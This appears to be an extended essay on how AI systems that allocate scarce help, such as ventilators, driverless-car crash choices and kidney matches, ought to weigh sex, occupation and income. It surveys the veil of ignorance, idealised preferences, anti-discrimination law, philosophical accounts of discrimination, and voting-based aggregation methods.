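Rawls also proposed the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Because they do not know whether a rule will favour them, they cannot tailor it to their own advantage.

Suppose a boy and a girl need the same ventilator, and whoever does not get it will die. With the ventilator, one child would have a 58% chance of surviving and the other a 50% chance, and each is equally likely to be the one with the better chance. A person behind the veil could turn out to be either child.

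| Rule | Boy's chance of survival | Girl's chance | Chance behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Boy always first | 54% | 0% | 27% |

Behind the veil, anyone who wanted to survive would choose equal weights if treatment were more likely to save one child than the other, but this reason disappears if the children's chances are identical. When treatment would save either with probability 0.50, "boy always first" and a coin toss both give someone behind the veil a 25% chance of survival, so a person who cares only about their own overall chance has no reason to prefer the coin toss. Rawls would prefer it because he thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off, and the boy-first rule gives the girl no chance.

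Sex selection before conception is harder still. Behind a veil of ignorance, people don't know who they will be, but we first have to decide which people are behind it. If only people who will actually exist take part, none of them can turn out to be a daughter who was never conceived because her parents selected a son. If possible people also take part, it is difficult to say what any of them would lose by never being conceived.

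Before anyone chooses, the veil also removes the belief that sons matter more. Somebody who sincerely holds that belief could object that the procedure assumes what it was supposed to show. Gabriel openly starts from the premise that people are free and equal. Some supporters of son preference will not accept the standard by which the method is fair, although most supporters of equality will.

For the worker and the broker, the answer depends on what the machine is allocating. People who did not know whether they were workers or brokers would have no reason to let a car favour brokers in a crash, especially since there are more factory workers. Compensation again gives a less certain result. Suppose an accident kills nine workers and one broker, costing each worker's family $1 million in income and the broker's family $4 million. A fund with $13 million could replace every loss or pay each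 family $1.3 million. A person equally likely to belong to any of the ten families would expect $1.3 million on average under both rules. If they thought of the fund as insurance, they would want it to replace the actual loss. If they wanted the poorest family to receive as much as possible, they would choose equal payments.

Gabriel expects that people behind the veil might also choose egalitarian principles or give priority to the worst off. The veil does not settle how that priority would apply in the crash. Taken literally, it could mean saving the worker because he is poorer, but others would reply that whoever is about to die is the worst off, whatever they earn.

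Social choice, the third approach in Gabriel's paper, combines individual judgements through a vote or a formula. This can give a rule legitimacy because people have endorsed it, but a majority could vote to put sons first.

### What people would want if they knew more

One could also ask what people would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. Gabriel calls such wants informed preferences, and the broader term is idealised preferences. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version, "coherent extrapolated volition", which combines what we would all want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

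This would remove some of the preference for sons. The elderly Korean mother whose neglected daughter now cares for her might have treated her children differently if she had known this would happen. Training machines on what parents choose today would not account for what they would choose with that knowledge. Gabriel also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little. A woman who says her brother deserves more could therefore be expressing what she has learned to put up with.

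But better information does not necessarily lead people to value sons and daughters equally. South Koreans who discovered that daughters stay closer to their parents began to prefer daughters, so a machine that followed their informed preferences might favour the girl. A father who thinks that only a son can continue the family line may not be making a factual mistake. Gabriel draws on David Hume to argue more generally that full information and consistent reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others.

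Idealisation has similar effects on the preference for brokers. Facts about finance and manufacturing would change some people's minds about who is more useful. Many Moral Machine users abandoned their preference for executives when they moved the sliders, so a little reflection may be enough to stop people ranking others by status. Reflection is less likely to settle whether high earners deserve their incomes or were lucky, because people can agree on how someone became rich and still disagree about whether they deserve the money.

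Designers could idealise further and ask what people would want if they were also impartial. That would probably remove both rankings, but only because impartiality rules them out. The designers would then be using their own idea of a better person to correct everyone else's preferences, so they would again be imposing their values.

### Fair claims, and the question of whom alignment serves

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel argued that it is not enough to align AI with human intentions or make it helpful, honest and harmless. These goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and the usual defence of them does not justify the system's behaviour to those parties. Gabriel and Keeling instead propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes and that people could publicly justify to one another.

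This fits the ventilator case better than a theory about satisfying a single user. The hospital is the system's customer, and a father may give the instructions, but the daughter has a claim to treatment, so we would have to ask what could justify the rule to her. It is less clear how to compare claims of different strength. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* describes one proposal, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, to respect claims in proportion to their strength, partly by introducing randomness into algorithmic decisions. But people who disagree about sons or brokers will also disagree about how strong each claim is.

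Two papers from 2026 question whether researchers have faced the problem at all. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. Most use preferences instead, which can reduce a complex judgement to a choice between two answers, and whose values to use gets little attention. They collected the papers by starting from four influential works, at least three of them about learning from human feedback, and following citations up to 2024. That method favours papers about preferences and misses recent work, so it probably overstates how narrow the field is now. The finding still matters because many developers use the influential methods they examined.

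LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed for it. A system can transparently do exactly what its buyer wants while benefiting one group and harming another. He uses predictive policing to show how different sources of misalignment can make each other worse. Biased arrest records embed and hide gaps between what developers, the police and the people in the data know, and the communities most affected are the least able to correct the model. He concludes that engineers cannot solve alignment once and for all, and that institutions have to manage it by letting affected people contest how a system works. In a hospital, patients and their families would need a way to challenge the weights. This would help the daughter only if somebody other than her father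 could challenge them on her behalf.

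## What does equal treatment require, and what does it leave undecided?

If a hospital's software gave a girl lower priority than a boy because of her sex, her family could challenge it under the law of almost any country. A factory worker given lower priority than a broker because of his job or income would usually have a weaker case. Sex is nearly always a protected characteristic, meaning the law forbids treating people less favourably because of it, but occupation and income rarely are.

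### Why the law protects the daughter better than the worker

Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) ends its list of forbidden distinctions with "national or social origin, property, birth or other status". The list does not mention occupation, though some of these terms may cover it. The United Nations committee on economic and social rights interprets "social origin" as inherited status, which fits a factory worker's child better than someone who took a factory job last year. In 2009 it also interpreted "other status" to include a person's economic and social situation, such as poverty or homelessness. A state that used a machine to save executives ahead of homeless people would probably breach the treaty that this committee monitors. It is less clear whether saving a broker ahead of a worker on a steady wage would also breach it.

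Some laws go further. Quebec forbids discrimination based on "social condition", and since 2016 France has forbidden it against people whose economic situation makes them vulnerable. Britain's Equality Act of 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, which do not include class or occupation.

Lawmakers have a good reason not to ban all distinctions by occupation, since a ban would forbid many that hardly anyone objects to. Employers need to prefer trained accountants for accounting jobs, for example, and health ministries may want to vaccinate nurses first. This reason does not apply when a car has to endanger one of two pedestrians.

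A ranking of occupations can still be unlawful because of its effect on women. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a trait, such as by giving boys a weight of 1.2. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages people with the trait, without adequate justification. Suppose 70 of 100 brokers are men and 80 of 100 care workers are women, and a machine puts brokers first. The machine doesn't use sex as a factor, but it gives priority to 78% of the men and 27% of the women. A female care worker could challenge the rule as indirect sex discrimination even where the law doesn't prohibit discrimination by occupation.

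The UN convention on discrimination against women (1979) also addresses the beliefs behind son preference. Article 5 requires governments to take measures to change customs based on the idea that either sex is inferior or superior, or on stereotyped roles for men and women. A government that has accepted this article cannot easily defend a preference for sons by calling it a local custom.

Not every government has accepted the convention in full. India declared that it would apply article 5 in line with its policy of not interfering in the personal affairs of any community without that community's initiative and consent. Saudi Arabia does not consider itself bound where the convention contradicts Islamic law. The United States signed the convention in 1980 but has never ratified it. The convention forbids reservations that defeat its purpose. Several governments have objected to some of the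 reservations other states have made, but the committee that monitors the convention can only urge states to withdraw them.

India's declaration would be a weak defence for a public hospital that ranked boys above girls for ventilators, because allocating ventilators is not a community's personal affair. The declaration matters more for decisions inside the family, such as which child's school fees to pay, and these are also the decisions a parent is most likely to ask a chatbot about.

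### A German rule for driverless cars

The most specific rules for machines come from Germany, where the transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop in 2016, chaired by a former constitutional judge. Rule 9 of its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

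Two parts of this rule seem to conflict, because a car that hits one person instead of five has apparently offset one victim against five. The Ethics Commission tries to reconcile them by arguing that when the car is programmed, nobody knows who will be hurt. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Once the victims are identifiable, the commission refuses to let a machine sacrifice one person to save several. It draws on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner.

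This argument works only if the program lowers everyone's risk. Suppose a car must hit either a group of five or a single pedestrian, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one who is alone. If the car always stays in its lane, and the group is in that lane half the time, each person's chance of dying is one in two. If the car always hits the single pedestrian, each person's chance is one in six. But a factory worker who walks home alone after the night shift will always be the single pedestrian, so in crashes of this kind the program raises her chance of dying from one in two to certainty. The commission's justification therefore fails for her, even though the program doesn't take her job into account.

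The commission also did not settle what a machine should do when several people are already in danger and it can only choose how many to save. The commission thought that demanding as few deaths as possible was reasonable, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

Parliament wrote part of rule 9 into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Section 1e of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm and puts human life above everything else. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not apply any further weighting by personal characteristics, so w, in the notation of the first section, must be the same for everyone.

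The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill bases the ban on human dignity and the right to life. It gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It doesn't mention occupation, but the list is only illustrative, and someone's job is plausibly a personal characteristic. If so, the ban protects a German factory worker from a driverless car more clearly than human-rights treaties do. The ban also matches what most people chose in the surveys of driverless cars when equal treatment was an option.

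The statute leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members, so a carmaker could probably program a vehicle to hit the smaller group and cite the duty to reduce harm. The government preferred an abstract rule because, according to the memorandum, no list of specific dilemmas could be complete. The ban on weighting by personal characteristics also applies only when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, so an engineer who decides how much room to leave a cyclist might never have to consider it.

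Enforcement could also be difficult. The federal motor transport authority may license a vehicle only if it meets the technical requirements, including this one. But for a transitional period, the memorandum allows a manufacturer's own declaration where the authority cannot yet test a requirement. An inspector can easily look for a line of code that mentions sex, but it is much harder to show that a system trained on millions of examples gives nobody extra weight.

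### Broader rules for AI

Few other rules on AI are as specific as the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It affirms the equal worth of every human being regardless of gender, social origin or economic condition of birth, among other grounds, and advises that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It covers brokers and workers more fully than most treaties do, but it is not binding.

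The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure that AI systems respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination under existing law, and they must adopt measures to overcome inequalities. The convention covers public authorities directly but gives each state some choice over how to deal with private companies.

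The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, dispatching ambulances and sorting emergency patients as high-risk. Their makers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU's older equality laws apply in the meantime.

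The Act has no list of protected characteristics of its own, so a company required to look for unlawful discrimination has to consult other laws, which protect sex much more consistently than occupation. A separate ban on "social scoring", in force since February 2025, may help the worker a little. It forbids systems that rate people by their social behaviour or personal traits and then treat them badly in unrelated settings, or worse than their behaviour warrants. Cars mostly fall outside the Act because the EU regulates them under its vehicle-approval rules.

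### American law moves away from unintended discrimination

In the United States, deliberately ranking boys above girls in hiring, lending or hospital care remains illegal, but rules against unintended discrimination, known as disparate impact, have weakened. An executive order in April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the law firm Saul Ewing). The Department of Justice (2025) and the Department of Transportation then removed this liability from their regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds organisations that receive federal money. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin but not sex, so these changes do not directly affect the daughter.

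The federal rules on credit discrimination dropped their "effects test" on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Suppose a lender's model gives brokers better terms than care workers. Before the change, a woman could have challenged the model under those rules by showing that it disadvantaged women without adequate justification. Now she would have to show that the lender treated women differently, for instance by deliberately using occupation as a substitute for sex. She might have other options, because liability for unjustified effects of this kind, known as disparate impact, survives in federal housing law and in many states (Mondaq, 2026). Congress also wrote it into employment law in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it there.

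Colorado had planned to go much further. Its 2024 AI law, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive one in any state, included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a replacement without that duty. The state senate majority leader, who sponsored both bills, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

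The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) concentrates on procedure. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about their job, loan, home, schooling or insurance. After an unfavourable decision, it must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct false data, and offer a review by a human with power to change the result, as far as is commercially reasonable. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

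These rights would help someone whose file contains a mistake. They would help much less if the data is right but the weights are unfair, because the right to correction does not extend to scores or predictions. A worker might learn that the system scored him below a broker, and why, but gain no new ground for objecting. A woman could still sue under the state's older discrimination laws, which the act leaves in place. The act makes developers and the companies that use their systems liable in proportion to their fault, and voids contracts that would shift this liability from one to the other.

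The act would do little about the ventilator or the school fees. Hospitals are exempt from most of its duties except when they hire, though they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody sells or configures them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature set aside $46,190 and two-fifths of a staff position for the first year.

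### What makes discrimination wrong?

A legal list does not explain why a trait belongs on it. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for occupations and for machines that nobody meant to bias.

Benjamin Eidelson, who developed one of the fullest accounts of discrimination in 2015, argues that it is wrong when it is disrespectful, above all when someone gives a person's interests less weight than an equal's. A weight of 1.2 for boys fits this description exactly, and so does the same weight for brokers. But a machine has no attitudes, so it cannot itself be disrespectful. If engineers choose the weight, or discover it and leave it in place, the disrespect is theirs. If a model picked up the weight from old records and nobody has noticed, it is hard to say who has been disrespectful.

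Deborah Hellman argued in 2008 that wrongful discrimination demeans people by treating them as lesser, and that whether it does so depends more on history and social context than on intentions. Her account handles the accidental weight better, because a rule that puts girls last can demean them whatever its designers intended. It also treats opposite rankings differently. Ranking cleaners below brokers repeats a familiar contempt for manual work, while ranking brokers below cleaners would probably not demean brokers in the same way. That difference may be right for a seat on a committee, but it is harder to accept in a rescue, where the broker ranked last loses his life whether or not the ranking demeans him. It also seems odd to say that the main thing wrong with letting the girl die is the message it sends.

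Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2014) argues that discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off, and that harm to those who are already badly off counts for more. His account doesn't require intent, so it is easy to apply to machines. It is harder to apply when two people have equal claims. If a boy and a girl need the same ventilator and would have the same chance of surviving with it, one of them will die under any rule, so giving boys a weight of 1.01 causes no extra deaths. A defender of the account can reply that all of these deaths now fall on girls, and that girls who hear of the rule will live with fear and lower standing. But if the rule were secret and girls were otherwise better off than boys, the account would give little reason to reject it. Most people who believe in equality would still object, and the idea of disrespect explains why.

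Preferring sons in the ventilator queue is wrong on all three accounts. The accounts differ more on occupation. On those based on demeaning and harm, favouring brokers is more objectionable than favouring workers.

### One flood, four equal rules

Even people who agree that sex and status should not count may disagree about whom a machine should save. Suppose a flood has cut off three houses, and a machine controls the only boat, which can reach just one of them in time. Anyone it does not reach will die. A broker, alone in the first house, called for help first and would have an 80% chance of surviving if rescued. Three brothers aged 5, 9 and 12 are in the second house, and each would have a 50% chance. An eight-year-old girl in the third house would have a 90% chance. Her parents work in a factory and have the lowest income of the three families.

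| Rule | Broker's chance | Each brother's chance | Girl's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore traits, answer calls in order | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Save the most people | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Draw lots between houses | 27% | 17% | 30% | 1.07 |
| Favour the poorest | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |

None of these rules treats boys as worth more than girls, or brokers as worth more than workers. But someone who saw only where the boat went might suspect a preference for sons when it went to the brothers, or for high earners when it went to the broker. We could test this by running the machine again with three sisters in place of the brothers, or a cleaner in place of the broker. Under the first three rules in the table, where the boat goes, or the odds in the draw, would stay the same. The last rule depends on income, so replacing the broker with a cleaner poorer than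 the girl's parents would change where the boat goes.

Ignoring people's traits does not settle where to send the boat, so the designer has to add another criterion, in this case the order of the calls. This favours people with a working phone and somebody to tell them whom to ring, even though it sounds neutral. Emanuel and colleagues rejected first-come, first-served for Covid treatment partly because it would benefit people who lived near hospitals. Even a rule that ignores sex can reproduce a bias through other data.

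### Should the numbers count?

Many people think saving the brothers is the obvious choice, and most participants in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to save the larger number. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers don't matter in themselves. In his example, one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance. He argued that each of the six stands to lose one life, so the five deaths would be worse for the five but not five times worse for anyone. He added that if the one person owned the drug, that person could keep it without wronging the others, and Taurek did not see why a stranger should have to judge differently.

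Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that because each person counts equally, more people count for more. On his view, the coin toss fails to give the additional people their due. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed an argument that does not rely on adding up the claims on each side. If one person faces one other, their claims balance, and a coin toss is fair. If another person then joins one side, Taurek would still toss the coin. She can complain that her life has made no difference to the decision, so her claim should break the tie.

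A defender of Taurek can answer that the newcomer has made a difference, since the coin toss gives her a 50% chance too. Michael Otsuka also objected that her claim prevails only when combined with the claim of the person beside her, so the argument may rely on the adding up it was meant to avoid. Even so, her complaint seems stronger than the defender's answer, because even if a thousand people joined her side, a coin toss would still give the single person on the other side an even chance.

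A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives everyone some chance of rescue and larger groups a greater one. In the flood, the machine could give each person one lot, so the brothers' house would have three chances in five of getting the boat. The broker's chance of survival would then be 16%, the girl's 18% and each brother's 30%, and 1.24 people would survive on average. Over a thousand such floods, about 260 more people would die than if the boat always went to the brothers. Supporters think that taking each person's claim seriously requires accepting these deaths. Someone who would have been among the 260 might prefer a machine that always tried to save the most people.

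A lottery is easiest to defend when the groups are equal in size and their members have equal chances of survival, because it then saves as many lives on average as any other way of choosing. If a boy and a girl have the same prospects, a random draw is easy to program and better than a tie-break by sex on any of the accounts of discrimination above.

### Years of life, and other people's interests

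Age is a personal trait, like sex, and German cars may not take it into account. But Norman Daniels and others have argued that age differs from sex because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, while a rule that favours boys disadvantages girls throughout theirs. A related argument, the "fair innings" view, holds that someone who has already had a normal lifespan has less claim to more years than someone who has not. Opponents reply that an old woman has as much to lose as anyone, because her remaining life is all she has left.

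Designers who count years of life also have to estimate them, and the estimates can bring back the distinctions they wanted to avoid. Women usually outlive men, so separate life tables would favour the daughter. Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%, so tables based on income would favour the broker over a worker of the same age. The worker's shorter life expectancy would become a reason not to save them. Using one table for everyone would avoid this, much as the September 11th fund used men's working lives for women too.

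Counting usefulness raises a similar problem even with equal weights. The first section's rule put a nurse ahead of another patient because her work would save lives. If the machine counts every benefit to other people, the broker could also gain priority. Suppose he manages the savings of 10,000 clients, and his death would cause each of them a nuisance that the designer values at one fifty-thousandth of a life. Together, these add 0.2 to his score, raising it from 0.8 to 1.0, above the girl's 0.9. Kamm would exclude such minor benefits from a decision about who lives. That seems right, because none of the clients could reasonably ask the girl to die to spare them that nuisance. The nurse could still gain priority, because her patients' lives are at stake too.

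### Should a machine correct existing disadvantage?

The rule that favours the worst off depends on what "worst off" means. The girl is worst off by income, but the youngest brother, who is five, is worst off by years lived so far. In a country where families neglect daughters, someone might also call the girl worst off because she is a girl, and the machine would then be weighting people by sex to correct for earlier weighting by sex.

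The law sometimes permits favouring a disadvantaged group. Article 4 of the convention on discrimination against women allows temporary measures in women's favour until they have equal opportunities. American regulators have become more hostile to such measures. The credit rule that took effect in July 2026 restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and Mondaq reports that the consumer finance agency thought programmes based on race or sex might be unconstitutional.

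In *Learning When Not to Measure*, Rathje (2024) thinks it is appropriate to compare groups when distributing resources and social roles, but not to compare the value of lives, as in triage. Correcting a disadvantage requires comparing groups to see which has received less, while Kantian respect for persons forbids such comparisons because it treats each human life as beyond measure. Rathje worries that training a language model to favour disadvantaged groups may still teach it that some groups count for more, and change only which ones. He supports his view with philosophical argument, not an experiment.

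His line is hard to apply to a ventilator, which is a resource that someone may need to survive. In 2020 Douglas White and Derek Angus described a lottery for a scarce Covid drug at a hospital system in Pennsylvania. It gave essential workers and patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods a chance about a quarter higher than the standard one. Its defenders could say that poor people had been more exposed to the virus and had worse care beforehand. The lottery also left everyone else with a chance, which a strict rule of saving the poorest first would not.

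A factory worker could reasonably welcome that lottery. It is harder to justify giving girls extra weight in a ventilator queue to make up for the neglect of other girls. A boy who loses his place as a result has neglected nobody, and the girls who died for lack of food or medicine gain nothing. If a girl in the queue is sicker because her family delayed taking her to hospital, a rule that saves the most people could put her last because she is less likely to survive. Extra weight would then make up for something that happened to her, but the reason for it would be the delay, which could also have happened to a boy.

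## Can a vote settle how much each person counts?

People who agree that sex and status should not count can still disagree about numbers, age and past disadvantage, and some people reject equal treatment altogether. Democracies usually settle lasting disagreements by voting. Computer scientists have tried something similar for machines, called aggregation, which combines many people's judgements into a single rule or ranking.

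### A voting system for driverless cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early example from 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website. Since even ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, they reasoned, a car could follow an approximation that society accepts. Their system has four steps:

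1. Each voter chooses between pairs of outcomes. The program describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or male executives in a group and whether they are crossing legally.
2. The program fits a model to each voter. The model is a list of numbers, one for each feature. To score an outcome, the program multiplies each feature by its number and adds up the results. An algorithm looks for the numbers that make the voter's actual choices most probable.
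3. The program averages all the lists.
4. When a car faces a new dilemma, it scores every option with the averaged list and takes the one with the highest score.

Suppose a voter's list gives 0.5 for sparing a boy and 0.3 for sparing a girl. The model assumes that people are slightly unpredictable, so a lead of 0.2 means this voter would spare the boy about 58% of the time. A lead of 1 would mean 84%. A larger lead therefore represents a more consistent voter, who can outweigh less consistent ones. If two voters lean towards the boy by 0.2 each and a third leans towards the girl by 0.7, the average favours the girl by 0.1, although the boy would win a majority vote.

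Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all the common voting rules would accept the option with the highest score after the averaging, so the averaging is the step that matters. In tests, the averaged list gave the same winner as an election among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But the individual models may be poor, because users made only about 14 choices each. In a simulation, models trained on 30 choices per voter found the right winner 84.3% of the time.

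The car would use the voters' preferences only if it could not avoid a crash and no law determined what it should do. In Germany, it could never use their preferences for saving one sex over the other. Noothigattu and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept, and ask whether gender and profession should play any part in deciding who lives.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues later applied the method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations should get donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made as many as 100 choices, and the models of their preferences predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, these voters knew the work and were affected by the results.

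### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the combination of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, but two or more combinations often tie. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked members of the public how to break these ties.

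They first asked 100 people to name four traits that a policy for allocating kidneys ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named by 80 people as a trait to consider and by 10 as one to ignore. The equivalent numbers were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as drinking, 44 and 9 for general health, 18 and 5 for having dependants, and 7 and 3 for contribution to society. Sex and income were not among the eight kinds of trait that more people wanted considered than ignored. The researchers kept the top three, although they had mentioned age as an example, which probably made people more likely to choose it.

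Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in every possible pair. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors by their wins:

chance that people choose A over B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

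The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1. The same patient at 70 got 0.07, so the model predicts that 93% of people (1 ÷ 1.07) would choose the younger one. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission got 0.0028.

Like the effects that the Moral Machine measured, these scores are not weights. If the first section's decision rule used them as weights, one patient of the first kind would count as much as 361 of the last kind, which no participant had endorsed. Freedman and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among combinations of that size.

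Even as tie-breakers, the scores made a large difference. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with them, the most popular kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular kind. Almost all of the change affected patients whose blood type made them hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, because only the order matters in a tie. This means a slight public preference can do as much harm as a strong one.

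Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores on real patients, and say doctors, patients and others with a stake would have to take part first. A later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used data from the same group at Duke University.

### Sixty votes against forty

Suppose a boy and a girl need the same ventilator, which would certainly save either of them. Of 100 voters, 60 would save the boy and 40 the girl. The same dilemma arises 1,000 times.

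| Rule | Girls who die | Boys who die | Voters who get their way, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1,000 | 0 | 60% |
| Lottery in proportion to votes | 600 | 400 | 52% |
| Fair coin | 500 | 500 | 50% |

If a modest majority of voters favours boys, majority rule means that all 1,000 deaths fall on girls. If eleven voters changed their minds, all the deaths would fall on boys instead. In ordinary politics, people who lose one vote may win the next, or care more about some other question. Here the same question recurs, and girls lose each time.

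The lottery is fair to the voters, since 40% of them decide 40% of the cases. It is still unfair to the girls, who are one and a half times as likely to die as the boys. The coin treats the children equally but ignores the voters. A supporter of majority rule could complain that the coin overrules 60 people to please 40, but those 60 only miss out on an outcome they prefer for strangers, while each girl who loses her place dies, and neither child is old enough to vote.

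The result also depends on which options the ballot's writer includes. These voters had to pick one child over the other. When Bigman and Gray let people choose to have cars programmed to treat men and women equally, nearly everyone did, so an option to treat the children equally might have beaten both of the others.

### Averaging and the tyranny of the majority

Averaging lets every voter's list affect the result, so it might seem gentler on minorities than majority rule. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) tested this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* with a simple model of two groups. Members of each group agree completely, and both groups have equally strong preferences. The paper calculates how often the smaller group would get its way when the two disagree.

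The minority wins less than its share, and its share of wins falls as the groups disagree more. In this model, a 40% minority wins about 37% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, and about 26% if they disagree about five in six. If they disagree about every dilemma, the minority wins none. The 40 voters in the ventilator example are in this position, where sex is the only difference between the options.

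People may also answer tactically. If the minority exaggerates its views, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group could gain by changing only its own answers. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, there is no equilibrium. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because no carmaker had promised to follow their answers, but a binding vote would give people a reason to do so.

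Other voting methods have faults too. If the program takes the median of each number on the voters' lists, a single voter cannot gain by lying, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. If the program picks one voter at random and does what that person wants, nobody has a reason to lie, and the minority's chance of winning equals its share of the voters. Critics say this method, the lottery in the table above, leaves too much to chance. Real groups are less uniform than those in the model, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if members of the same group disagreed with each other.

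### Are majorities likely to be right?

Someone might accept 1,000 deaths to none if the majority's answer were probably correct. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how this could happen. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of finding the right answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues quote other researchers who similarly hope that individual moral mistakes will cancel out when a machine combines many people's views. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) accordingly looks for rules that come as close as possible to an approximate "ground-truth ethical principle".

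But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation makes the majority right about 2% of the time. Adding voters cancels out random mistakes but not mistakes that people share. Where inheritance and dowry give most families the same reason to favour sons, asking more families would only make the wrong answer more certain to win. To know whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong, we would need some idea of the right answer before counting the votes.

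### Which preferences should count?

Several philosophers and economists have proposed removing some preferences before adding up the rest. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted society to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but argued in 1977 that it should ignore antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. He also replaced mistaken preferences with informed ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he would count a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug as preferring the right one.

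The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead objected to counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get rather than what one wants for oneself. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his argument that counting them amounts to double counting. In the ventilator case, the boy and the girl each want to live, so there is one preference on each side. If the machine adds the preferences of the 100 voters, the boy leads by 61 to 41, and his claim has become stronger only because other people think more of him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this is not double counting, since each voter's preference counts once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, so Dworkin's argument has to rest on the idea that a child's claim to treatment should not depend on popularity.

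The two filters give different results:

| Preference | Remove antisocial preferences | Remove external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Save the boy, because I despise girls | Ignored | Ignored |
| Save the boy, because families need heirs | Counted | Ignored |
| Save my son, because he will support me | Counted | Counted |
| Save the broker, because he manages my savings | Counted | Counted |
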